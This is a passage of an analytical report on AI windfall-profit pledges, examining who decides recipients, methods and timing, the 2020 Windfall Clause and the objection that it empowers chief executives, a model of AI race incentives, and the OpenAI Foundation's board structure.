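# Who Decides Where AI Windfall Money Goes: Developer Discretion over Recipients, Methods and Timing

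## What a promise to share AI profits leaves open

A windfall pledge is a promise, made before the money exists, to give away part of extreme future profits or wealth from artificial intelligence (AI). Several AI companies and some of their founders have made such pledges. They expect AI to bring very large gains to the owners of a few firms, while many other people may lose their wages, and they present the pledge as a way for the public to share in the gains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk have promised about $300 billion to philanthropic projects, more than three times the size of the Gates Foundation, according to *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (De Vynck and Tiku, 2026).

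Such a promise usually specifies a percentage of a company's shares, of a founder's wealth, or of profits above some threshold, but it can settle almost nothing about who will receive the money. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to a stockholder vote. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) put the stake at around $100 billion if the company reached the $2 trillion valuation investors envisioned. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives only examples of how the money could be used, saying the company "might explore" large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to "specific populations", though it rules out lobbying and political giving. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had yet to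 resolve how their schemes would work, how transparent they would be and who would choose the beneficiaries.

The giver's discretion is the freedom it keeps, after making the promise, to choose recipients, method, timing and conditions. The distributor is the body that receives the pledged money and passes it on or spends it. It may be a nonprofit, like the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of OpenAI, or a company that the giver wholly owns, like Anthropic's fund.

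Companies have ordinary reasons to fix the amount before choosing the recipients. Shareholders need to know how much of the company they are giving up, and Jay Ritter, who studies stock market flotations at the University of Florida, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an early announcement helps investors "know what they're buying". They have less need to know which charities will benefit. No one in 2026 can say what people will lack when the profits arrive, and allocation is hard to agree on. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a model contract for AI firms, gives a formula for the amount but leaves open whether the money should be split equally among countries, split equally among people, or sent to poorer countries first. Five years later, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) listed nearly the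 same questions as unanswered. Critics also see a less innocent reason. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, accused Anthropic of courting public favour while "still holding control and resisting disclosure".

### Four choices in one invented pledge

Suppose a firm pledges $10 billion a year, the annual amount if the givers spread the $300 billion over thirty years. For the first five years, the firm distributes the money as equal cash payments. Then its managers replace the payments with grants they choose. The firm keeps its promise throughout because the amount never changes.

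Even "equal" payments depend on whom the firm chooses to include. If it divided $10 billion among 8 billion people, each would get $1.25. Divided among the nearly 700 million people whom Dennis and colleagues count as living in extreme poverty, the same sum would give each about $14, and 10 million workers who had lost their jobs to AI would get $1,000 each. The firm can define the group however it likes. If its managers chose grants instead, they might give $10 million each to a thousand organisations, and the recipients would probably be limited to those that the managers had heard of or that knew how to apply.

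The method of giving determines how much the recipients can choose for themselves. People who receive cash can decide how to spend it, but if the money goes to a hospital as a grant, the hospital decides. Shares give people a stake that rises and falls in value with the company. Musk has promised one share of SpaceX "to every kid in America", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Dennis and colleagues make a decent argument for shares, in their case held by a public fund that pays out the dividends. If AI disrupts the economy badly, AI companies will presumably be worth more, so the payments grow when people most need them. Free services are the method closest to marketing. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic will give $10,000 and free credits to use Claude to each of at least 400 organisations that host members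 of its Claude Corps, a fellowship scheme. Credits help an organisation that needs the product, but they also get its staff used to it, and they cost the giver less than their list price if it normally sells the product at a profit.

How soon the public receives the money depends a good deal on the distributor's legal form. An American foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment's value each year. This is a payout rule, meaning a binding requirement to distribute a set amount or share by a set date. A limited liability company (LLC), the form Anthropic has chosen for its fund, has no such duty. If the invented firm puts its first $10 billion into a foundation that spends the minimum, the public receives about $500 million that year. If it uses an LLC, the public may receive nothing, and the firm can still truthfully announce that it has committed $10 billion. Delay can be legitimate,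 since invested money can grow and needs may be greater later.

Finally, the promise leaves open what conditions recipients must meet, such as providing data or publicity, signing legal releases or using a product. In the cash years the invented firm might ask only for a bank account number, or it might ask each person to sign away the right to sue over a lost job. In the grant years it might ask a school to teach with its software. Some conditions aim to help the recipient. Progresa, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, paid mothers who kept their children in school and took them for medical check-ups. It therefore makes sense to ask whose interest a condition serves.

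### Rules, favours and publicity

One test political scientists use to separate fair from unfair ways of handing out benefits also suits AI windfall money. In *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism*, a study of how politicians use benefits to win votes, Stokes, Dunning and colleagues (2012) ask whether a scheme's criteria are formal and public, and whether those criteria actually shape who gets what.

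Progresa passes on both counts. The federal budget sets out the formula, the cash goes to households in the bottom fifth of incomes, and audits by random-sample survey have found that recipients closely match the official criteria. An emergency food programme in Argentina had formal rules but failed on the second count. In one town the mayor's office kept altering the list of recipients in ways that would win votes, and the political scientist Rebecca Weitz-Shapiro found partisan interference in 85 of the 127 municipalities she studied. A scheme that fails on the first count can still look respectable. Before the Australian elections of 1990 and 1993, the Labour government gave out grants for sports stadiums. The department in charge named "community need" as a leading criterion but never released any measure of it. A company fund that promised to serve the public benefit without publishing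 how it judged benefit would have the same defect.

Rule-based distribution means giving benefits under published criteria that the distributor actually follows, regardless of the recipient's loyalty. The definition mentions loyalty because a distributor can openly follow a rule that rewards it. In 1985, for example, a minister in Singapore told a news conference that the government would improve public housing in the ruling party's constituencies first.

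Patronage means giving or withholding benefits depending on whether the recipient supports, or stays silent about, the giver. Stokes and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for favours to party members, and call the wider trade of benefits for votes clientelism. Reputational targeting, which is milder and harder to spot, means choosing recipients for the goodwill or political favour they bring the giver rather than for need or effect. The recipient need not promise anything. Stokes and colleagues quote an old boss of Tammany Hall, the Democratic machine in New York, who used to arrive at fires as soon as the engines did and find rooms and clothes for the families. "It's philanthropy, but it's politics, too," he said. The families needed the help, so what he did at any single fire would have looked like charity. Evidence of reputational targeting therefore usually has to come from the pattern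 over many gifts.

All of this can happen to the invented pledge once managers pick the grants. Suppose they fund a job-training charity in the home state of a senator who is drafting an AI bill. Choosing it to please the senator would be reputational targeting. Ending the grant because the charity's director has criticised the firm would be patronage, and requiring the charity to train people on the firm's own software would be conditional giving. The managers may also have picked the charity simply because it was the best one they could find. Discretion does not have to lead to favouritism. Members of the US Congress help constituents with all sorts of problems under no published scheme, and they generally help whoever asks. In the cash years, the firm's admirers and its loudest critics receive the same payment, so nobody has to trust the managers' motives.

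A firm spends its own money, whereas politicians spend public money, so a firm has some claim to keep its criteria private. Stokes and colleagues suspect that distributors hide their criteria mostly when the criteria would look unfair if published, but this is a conjecture about politicians. A private funder can have harmless reasons for secrecy, for instance that applicants would tailor their proposals to any published rule. Still, a firm that has taken public credit for promising to benefit everyone has a weaker claim to privacy than a donor who promised nothing.

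### If wages shrink

Most people can be relaxed about how rich donors spend their money because they live on wages, or on pensions and benefits to which they have a legal right. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a future in which AI systems outperform job seekers at any productive task, leaving many people unemployable. Economists disagree about whether anything like this will happen. If it did, developers' discretion over windfall money would matter much more, because people without wages might depend on that money.

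Workers have bargaining power because employers need their work. Once a machine does the job as well for less, a strike costs the firm nothing. Workers who lose their income also lose their power as customers. A legal claim could take the place of wages, as a state pension does, because a pensioner can appeal if the state underpays. A windfall pledge does not normally give its eventual beneficiaries such a claim. Even in the 2020 model contract, the firm's contract is with the distributor. People without work would depend on the giver's goodwill and on their votes, which are of little use against a firm in another country.

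Dependence of this kind can keep people quiet even when nobody threatens them. Stokes and colleagues explain how this works in elections. A single vote almost never changes the result, so a voter normally loses nothing by backing the party she prefers. Once a party ties her benefits to her vote, she loses them at once if she defects, while the better policies she hopes for still depend on how thousands of other people vote. Each voter therefore has a reason to comply, even if all of them would be better off refusing. The same reasoning applies to a charity or household deciding whether to criticise the company that funds it. But $1,000 a year is not enough to live on, so full dependence would require pledges far larger than the invented pledge, or far fewer recipients.

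The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign with more than a thousand signatories, concludes that people will need a permanent and unconditional income because it gives them bargaining power and the freedom to say no. This seems right as long as the payer cannot stop paying. During the cash years of the invented pledge, no critic has to fear being singled out, but the recipients as a group are at risk because the firm can end the whole scheme, as it does in year six. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar danger between states, in which a country comes to rely on foreign AI systems and the supplier threatens to cut off access unless the country changes its policies.

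### The case for leaving the choice to the giver

Private givers can move faster than governments, since a board can approve in a week what a legislature might debate for a year. They can also take risks more easily, because a failed project wastes no taxpayer's money. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the new AI donors to behave like start-up investors, with flexible capital and ambitious bets. Anthropic gives flexibility as its reason for choosing an LLC, which can pay individuals in ways that an American charity cannot. John D. Rockefeller's oil fortune set a good precedent by paying for medical research and for public health campaigns around the world.

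Private givers can also support causes that voters would not. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it does the most good. Some of its adherents care deeply about animal welfare and people not yet born. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised the movement, especially for these less conventional interests, and it is hard to imagine an elected government funding them on any scale. Governments also neglect foreigners. Taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the state that collects them, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Elected politicians practise favouritism too, as they did with the Argentine food lists and the Australian stadiums.

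These are real advantages, but they do not all support the same kind of discretion. The neglect of foreigners is a reason to send money abroad, but a firm could do that under a published rule, with equal payments to the poorest households in the poorest countries. Speed and risk-taking are reasons to let a firm choose its methods more than its recipients. The point about unpopular causes is the hardest to answer, but it applies only to a giver that can risk being unpopular, and a company that needs permits, contracts or light regulation often cannot. Competence is also a concern. Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology magnates who mistook their professional expertise for philanthropic wisdom.

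### Five questions for every case

Real arrangements mix these features, and a scheme can bind the giver on one point while leaving it free on the rest. The same five questions therefore apply to each of them:

1. Who picks the recipients?
2. Who picks the method?
3. Who sets the timing?
4. What does the giver demand in return?
5. Who can overrule the choice?

The answer to the fifth question depends largely on who distributes the money. A distributor is independent if the giver cannot appoint, remove or instruct its members. A charity run by the company's own directors is not independent, even if it has a separate name and bank account. A distributor is democratically accountable if the public chooses it, or if it answers to the public, through elections, random selection or law. A board of trustees that fills its own vacancies, for example, would be independent of the giver but not accountable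 to anyone else. The invented pledge has neither kind of distributor, so nobody could stop the firm when it dropped the cash payments.

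## The Windfall Clause: a model contract and the objection that it empowers chief executives

In the invented pledge, nobody could stop the firm from dropping its cash payments, because it had never promised the money to anyone in particular. Under the Windfall Clause, a model contract from 2020, a firm would sign an agreement with a distributor years before any windfall arrived, and the distributor could sue if the firm did not pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worked out the size of the payment and its legal footing with some care, but said much less about who would run the distributor. In 2023 a critic argued that the heads of AI companies would end up directing the money themselves.

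### What the firm would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall, roughly, as annual profit before tax of at least 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They found no company in history that had earned so much. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of gross world product, and only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had passed the 0.1% threshold at which payments would begin.

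Like income tax rates, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The proposal's main example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world product | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
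| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm owes about 9.8% of its profit. A firm would have to earn more than a tenth of world product before paying the 50% rate, so the clause is less drastic than that rate makes it sound. A firm that earned exactly a tenth would owe about 18% of its profit. The 1% rate is mainly meant to get firms used to paying. A firm that has paid small sums for years will also struggle to persuade a court that it never meant the contract to bind it.

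A firm might sign because the promise costs little while a windfall remains unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If they discount future payments by 10% a year, the obligation has an expected cost today of about $649 million. That is roughly 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences gave in 2015, when it was the largest American corporate donor of cash. In return, the firm can hope for goodwill from customers, easier recruitment and less risk that a government will seize its assets.

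An older windfall shows how these motives can shape a gift. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered a large cheque for social welfare to the colonial government, whose goodwill it needed. The money might have done some good, but the governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the company's profits.

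American courts would probably enforce the clause. They tend to uphold promises to charities, especially when the charity has already acted on the promise, and shareholders in Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, would have about three years from the signing to challenge it. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a company earning trillions might find loopholes or corrupt the courts. They suggest that the firm should pay the distributor's legal fees and even give it access to any AI that would help the firm win in court. But these protections are useless if the distributor does not want to sue, and it may well decide not to if the firm's managers have picked its board.

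### Four aims that get in each other's way

The proposal sets four aims for spending the money. The spending should be effective, doing as much good as possible per dollar. The distributor should be accountable, so that nobody can divert the money to narrow interests. It should also be legitimate, which O'Keefe and colleagues take to mean that everyone has some voice in how the money helps them. The arrangement also has to appeal to firms, or none will sign.

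Effectiveness and legitimacy soon conflict. The cheapest ways to save lives are mostly in the poorest countries, so a distributor that cared only about results might send nothing to a laid-off clerk in Ohio, who might reasonably ask what say she had in the decision. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving each country a set amount every year, perhaps in proportion to its population, but this would move money away from the places where it does the most good. Similarly, the charity evaluator GiveWell found that deworming and malaria prevention did more good per dollar than cash grants, yet many people would presumably vote for the cash.

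One proposed accountability safeguard limits how much any single country can receive, so that a government that corrupts one grant cannot take everything. But the limit could also block a large grant to a country in the middle of an epidemic, so O'Keefe and colleagues would let a supermajority of the fund's managers waive it.

For developer discretion, the most important conflict is between accountability and the need to attract firms. The clause is partly meant to reduce powerful people's influence over how windfall profits are spent, and O'Keefe and colleagues insist that the power to choose beneficiaries should extend beyond private hands. Yet they also suggest attracting firms by giving them "some influence over how the windfall is spent", and they set no limit on how much. Firms will want a lot of influence, and because signing is voluntary, they are in a strong position to bargain for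 it.

### Three possible distributors

An appendix to the proposal sketches three distributors. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that these are rough ideas and that firms could use all of them, a mixture or something else.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a grant-maker run by experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology, who would fund whatever the evidence showed to be most cost-effective. Either several managers would have to approve each grant, or any one manager could veto a suspicious one. The managers would come from different countries, might vote anonymously, and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own nation. They might also earn bonuses for producing more years of healthy life per dollar, as measured by an independent auditor.

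The fund could also use "contract plaintiffs", an idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue the managers of a charity for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. Manne proposes that a charity's founding documents give an outside party a contractual right to monitor the managers and sue them if they fail to advance the charity's purpose.

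This would be a real improvement on having no one to complain to. A contract plaintiff could probably stop a manager from hiring a relative, but it would be much harder to prove that a grant to an opera house breached a duty to improve global welfare, because reasonable people disagree about what that duty requires. Someone must also choose the plaintiff and pay for the lawsuits. If the firm did both, the plaintiff would have the same weakness as a distributor whose board the firm had picked.

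The firm would benefit because people would associate its brand with successful projects. The fund might have to supply photographs, videos and reports for the firm's publicity, and it could require grant recipients to publicise their connection to the firm. A clinic that wanted money for malaria drugs might have to put the firm's name on the door, and its staff might hesitate to criticise the firm in public.

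The second distributor, the Windfall Trust, would hold the money for everyone alive, or perhaps every adult, in equal shares. If it divided the whole $488 billion among 10 billion people, each would get about $49 a year. The trustees could also invest some of the money for people born later. They would owe the beneficiaries the same legal duties as any other trustees, and beneficiaries could enforce those duties. To guard against governments seizing the money, the contract could create several trusts in different countries and cut off any that became corrupt.

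Everyone on Earth would then have a reason to wish the firm well. The Trust might also offer the firm's owners a "lucrative buyout" of the company or its assets, as O'Keefe and colleagues put it, so some of the pledged money would flow back to them. At a fair price, this could be a good deal for the public, which would own a very valuable AI company, but trustees friendly with the firm could overpay. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a majority of living beneficiaries might have to agree to the purchase, though it is hard to see how anyone would organise that vote.

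The AI for Good Fund would spend the money on using AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. An oversight body would divide it among specialist teams in fields such as health, infrastructure and environmental science. The body's members might include national governments, development experts, elected representatives and AI firms. It could release money only to the teams, which would decide how to spend it.

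AI firms would gain the most from this version. They would help decide which teams got funding, and the projects would advertise what AI can do. A firm could also pay part of its debt in services, such as access to its models. O'Keefe and colleagues sensibly would allow this only when a team asked for the services, but a team may feel pressure to ask if its budget depends on a body with AI companies on its board.

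None of the sketches settles who would appoint the people in charge. O'Keefe and colleagues mention popular election as one option elsewhere, but they do not include it in the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund or the Windfall Trust. It is therefore impossible to tell whether either would be independent of the firm under the previous section's definitions.

### Larks's objection

A writer who goes by Larks on the Effective Altruism Forum saw this as the main danger. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (Larks, 2023) begins by arguing that most chief executives can spend little money as they please. Most of a company's revenue goes on expenses, and the board oversees dividends, share buybacks and large acquisitions. A founder who still owns 10% of the company can do as they like with a tenth of the profits, but a hired chief executive usually owns far less.

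Once a firm has signed the clause, a large share of its profit no longer belongs to the shareholders. Larks expects managers to decide where it goes, since "for the benefit of humanity" could mean almost anything and the beneficiaries are unlikely to sue. The chief executive could not spend the money on luxuries, but very rich people often care more about politics. Larks argues that for them, controlling a huge charitable account is roughly as good as owning it. If the founder in the $5 trillion example owned 10% of his firm, the other shareholders, many of them ordinary people with pensions and index funds, would bear about $439 billion of the $488 billion cost.

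American law would do little to stop him. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that courts seem willing to let managers direct company donations to their "pet charities". They use this to show that shareholders would have trouble blocking the clause, but it supports Larks's case at least as much.

Larks worries more about the race to build advanced AI than about inequality. A company rushing to beat its rivals may skimp on safety. The clause ought to slow the race by making winning less valuable and giving the losers a share of the profits. But if the winning company's chief executive controls the donations, winning becomes more valuable to him, and his rivals have more to fear from losing. An executive might not care much whether IBM's shareholders got rich, but he might try very hard to keep trillions of dollars away from George Soros or Peter Thiel, depending on his politics.

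### When the pledge makes winning worth more

A formula original to this report shows when this argument works. Let *s* be the share of the company that the chief executive owns, *w* the share of profit that the company has pledged, and *c* the fraction of the pledged money that the executive directs. Let *v* be the value to him of directing a charitable dollar, compared with owning one. For example, *v* is 0.5 if he would give up 50 cents of his own money to direct a dollar of the company's donations.

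Without a pledge, his stake in the profits is simply *s*. With the pledge, he keeps his share of what is left and gains some control over the rest:

*s*(1 − *w*) + *vcw*

The pledge therefore raises his stake when *s*(1 − *w*) + *vcw* > *s*. Subtracting *s* from both sides and dividing by *w* leaves a simple condition:

*vc* > *s*

Suppose he owns 10% of the company, the company pledges 50% of its profit, and *v* is 0.5. If he directs all the donations (*c* = 1), his stake in winning triples from 0.10 to 0.30, with 0.05 from the profit he still owns and 0.25 from the value of controlling the donations. If he directs none of them (*c* = 0), his stake halves to 0.05.

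The final condition does not depend on the size of the pledge, so a smaller pledge reduces the effect but does not reverse it. In the $5 trillion example, where the firm owes only 9.8% of its profit, the founder's 10% is worth $500 billion before the pledge. Afterwards he owns $451 billion and, with full control, directs another $488 billion, which he values at $244 billion. Together these are worth $695 billion to him, almost $200 billion more than before.

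The condition also depends heavily on how much of the company the executive owns. With *v* at 0.5, a founder who owns 10% gains overall once he directs more than 20% of the donations, while a hired executive who owns 1% needs to direct only a little over 2%. The clause is therefore most likely to tempt executives who own the least. This seems to make Larks's worry more serious, because it is easier to prevent a manager from controlling a charitable fund than from having any influence on it.

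The weakest part of the argument is the value it assumes for *v*. Larks thinks *v* is close to 1 for politically ambitious billionaires, which seems plausible for some of them, but offers no evidence beyond general knowledge of how such people behave. A founder with 10% of the company and little interest in giving might have a *v* of 0.05, and then the pledge would leave him worse off even if he controlled every pledged dollar. Limits on what the money can fund also reduce *v*. For example, a ban on political spending would rule out most of what Larks fears executives want.

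### Would an outside distributor solve the problem?

One reader replied to Larks that all three distributors in the appendix seem to be outside the company's control. If so, *c* is close to zero and the clause weakens the executive's incentive to race, as intended. Larks answered that the objection was to how firms would probably carry out the clause. Larks knew of no firm that had signed such a pledge and then set up a legally binding trust to receive the money. If one did, its managers would presumably have a lot of say over who ran the trust.

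The reader's reply is right about the 2020 proposal, since O'Keefe and colleagues plainly did not want chief executives to choose the recipients. But Larks's answer has held up fairly well as a prediction. Valenti wrote in *The Intelligence Dividend*, an August 2026 proposal to revive the idea, that the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf", and Anthropic's new fund is a company that Anthropic owns.

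The appendix also leaves *c* somewhat above zero. Suppose the winning firm held a quarter of the seats on the AI for Good Fund's oversight body, and this gave its chief executive effective control of a quarter of the money. With the other numbers unchanged, his stake would be 0.1125, slightly more than the 0.10 he started with. The calculation is crude, because several AI firms might share those seats and a minority can lose every vote. But the firm that supplies all the money may have more influence than its seats suggest.

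Another reader asked whether putting the company's own board in charge of the donations would help. Larks thought it would help only a little. Directors would stop an executive from spending the money on yachts, but they would probably defer to him when choosing between a good charity and a bad one. At many technology companies, the directors are also the executive's friends, or he holds special shares that let him outvote everyone else.

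A third suggestion was to let shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. This would fix the executive's incentives. A founder with 10% of the shares would direct 10% of the donations, so *c* would equal *s*, and his stake would fall as long as he preferred owning a dollar to directing one. In the example above, it would drop to 0.075. Larks agreed this would be an improvement but pointed out that shareholders who already give to charity could cut their own donations by the same amount. The clause would then make no difference for them. Shareholder direction would also leave the choice with the people who own AI companies, so it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks the public should decide.

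### What a model of the race shows

Two years before Larks's post, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reached a much more hopeful conclusion in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They built a mathematical model in which each firm chooses a level of safety between 0, where disaster is certain, and 1, where it is impossible. Safety slows a firm down. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins, but a disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

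How much safety the leader chooses depends on its "enmity", which is how bad it considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. When firms know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead with an enmity of 0.5 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

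If every firm signs a windfall clause, losing becomes less painful because some of the winner's prize goes to causes the losers also value. The size of the effect depends on "donation enmity", which measures how much firms dislike how the money is spent. Suppose the firms pledge half the prize. If donation enmity is 0.2, the leader's safety in the model rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Its expected payoff also rises, from 0.4 to about 0.65, because it is far more likely to survive to enjoy the half it keeps. If donation enmity is 0.9, safety rises only to 0.44 and the expected payoff falls to about 0.24, so the leader would be better off refusing to sign.

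Bova and colleagues find that firms would often benefit from signing, especially when the race is dangerous. In their standard case of two firms, firms benefit from pledging the entire prize as long as donation enmity is at most about 0.4. They say that donation enmity depends on who allocates the money. But they assume that the winner and the losers feel the same way about the donations. This is reasonable if an independent fund is buying malaria nets, but much less so if the winner is funding its founder's favourite causes.

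Suppose instead that the winner values the money it directs as much as profit, and that the losers resent that money as much as they would resent the winner's profit. The clause then drops out of the equations, and the firms race exactly as they would without it. Larks's stronger result, in which the race becomes more dangerous, also requires treating the chief executive and the company as separate, so that the executive gains control of money that would otherwise have gone to other shareholders. Larks and Bova and colleagues can both be right because they assume different distributors.

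### Naming the recipients in advance

Larks proposes fixing the beneficiaries when the firm signs, ideally with every firm choosing the same ones. An executive would then have no donations to direct, and if every firm had chosen the same beneficiaries, rivals would know that the money would go to the same people whoever won. Larks lists eleven candidates. Some, such as King Charles II and Larks, are not serious, and Larks considers none of the others ideal. Equal cash payments to everyone in the world would be hard to deliver. Payments to all Americans would be easier but would exclude most of humanity for no good reason. The US government and the United Nations would, in Larks's view, waste a lot of the money.

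Another candidate on the list is a bank account that nobody ever touches, which would slightly benefit everyone who holds dollars by keeping inflation down. If the only aim is to slow the race, it hardly matters whether the money does any good, provided no executive controls it. Anyone who also wants the money to help people needs a better recipient.

Naming the recipients would make the promise easier to enforce as well. Courts in California and New York generally enforce a charitable promise only if somebody has acted on it. A named charity that had hired staff because of the pledge could easily show this, and it would have a strong reason to sue. The firm would also have to choose the recipients in public, before it had trillions of dollars to win people over with.

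Naming the recipients at signing has drawbacks, however. A firm that signed in 2026 for a windfall in 2060 would be guessing what people will need 34 years later. Some of the named charities might have closed by then, or become complacent after decades of expecting a fortune. Firms might also be less willing to sign, since being able to direct the money later is part of a pledge's appeal to them. And a firm could still pick beneficiaries for their popularity, though it would have to do so at the start, when outsiders could more easily object.

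Naming a group of people and a rule would probably be better than naming an organisation. For example, a contract could promise equal cash payments to the poorest tenth of the world's households and leave an outside statistical agency to identify them. The recipients would change over time, but nobody at the firm would choose them. This would rule out medical research and other things that cash payments do not buy. A contract could reserve part of the money for those and give it to a fund whose managers the firm could not appoint, which would at least limit the amount in dispute.

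### What became of the Windfall Trust

One of the three distributors has led to a real organisation. *The Windfall Trust*, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, proposes a fund that would belong to all humanity. Everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share, and payments would start with the poorest people and grow into a worldwide minimum income. The institute was working on the fund's legal structure, investment rules and governance, and in late 2024 it was turning the project into a separate nonprofit, also called the Windfall Trust.

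*Windfall Trust*, Anna Yelizarova's early outline of the project, proposed a set of legal entities that could receive money under a Windfall Clause. She wanted to investigate a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Singapore company and a waqf, a form of Islamic perpetual trust. She thought a prototype would take a year and cost about $100,000, provided that lawyers worked for free, and that a more sophisticated version would take over five years. The prototype would also have let ordinary donors send money through the system, to test it with small sums before any windfall arrived.

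Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the organisation, later became more doubtful about the clause itself. In *The Missing Institution* (Yelizarova), she called the original version "likely insufficient", because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits to put off reaching the threshold indefinitely. O'Keefe and colleagues had anticipated some of this, and their contract would cover a firm's subsidiaries and count any profit from selling its AI to another company towards the total. But they had no full answer to reinvestment, since a firm that spends its income on building more data centres can report modest profits for years, and much of that spending may be sensible.

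Yelizarova therefore looked at other ways to fund a global dividend. Shares in AI companies would give the public a legal claim harder to evade, but someone would have to acquire them early and guess correctly which companies will profit. Governments could tax the gains from AI and send part of the revenue to an international fund, though they would struggle to coordinate. AI companies could also require customers that automate away much of their workforce to pay into the fund, but she admitted that this would last only as long as the companies wanted to cooperate. She described the fund's institutional form as still experimental.

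Since then the organisation has mostly turned to advising governments. The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* organises policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI. In July 2026 the Trust helped run a workshop in Washington at which 46 people from AI companies, trade unions and other groups planned for two possible futures, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future*. The Trust also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a survey about sharing AI wealth. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from the think tank CSIS, describes the Trust as a "policy accelerator".

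In August 2026 the Windfall Trust also became one of 14 organisations to share $1 million in grants from OpenAI, along with up to $1 million in credits for its models. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says the Trust's grant will support working groups on AI and the economy in several countries. An equal split would give each organisation about $71,000, which is too little to amount to capture, and OpenAI says it wants grantees to challenge its ideas. But if the Trust became a distributor, it would be safer not to depend on grants from companies it might have to sue.

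The change of direction is understandable, since no firm had committed to paying into the fund and it would have had little to distribute. But as a result, a company that wanted to sign a Windfall Clause in 2026 could not name the Windfall Trust as its distributor and start paying. It would probably have to help create one, and its managers would then have the influence over the distributor's make-up that Larks warned about.

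## The OpenAI Foundation: a charity that shares its board with the company

OpenAI already had a distributor in the nonprofit it began as in 2015. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. To attract investors, it later created a for-profit subsidiary, which grew into the company that sells ChatGPT. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept a 26% stake in the business, which has made it the richest charity in the United States. But nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board, and they have wide freedom to decide how much to give away each year and to whom.

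### What the attorneys general required

To restructure, OpenAI needed no objection from the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told him that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions". By then, Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, had pressed OpenAI into leaving the nonprofit in control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter.

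The attorneys general of Delaware and California both set conditions. Under the conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the company from releasing a model. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the company to give the nonprofit staff, research and AI models free of charge when it reasonably needs them. If they disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

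These terms give the Foundation a lot of power over the company but hardly limit how it spends its money. None of the California memorandum's 28 numbered paragraphs sets a minimum payout, a deadline or a class of recipients. One paragraph requires the Foundation to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission or a move out of California, but that paragraph would not require notice of a $10 billion gift to a single university. Members of the Foundation's strategy committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, which gives his staff a chance to ask where the money is going.

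An attorney general can take legal action as well as make requests. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity. Both she and Bonta are elected, so the Foundation is democratically accountable in a limited sense, to the voters of two American states. But a court would probably not overturn a grant unless it fell clearly outside the Foundation's mission. Larks complained that "for the benefit of humanity" could mean almost anything, and the Foundation's mission is no more precise.

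### One group of directors, two boards

Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* quotes OpenAI's October 2025 list of the foundation's eight directors, which included Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. All but one also sat on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Bret Taylor chairs both boards.

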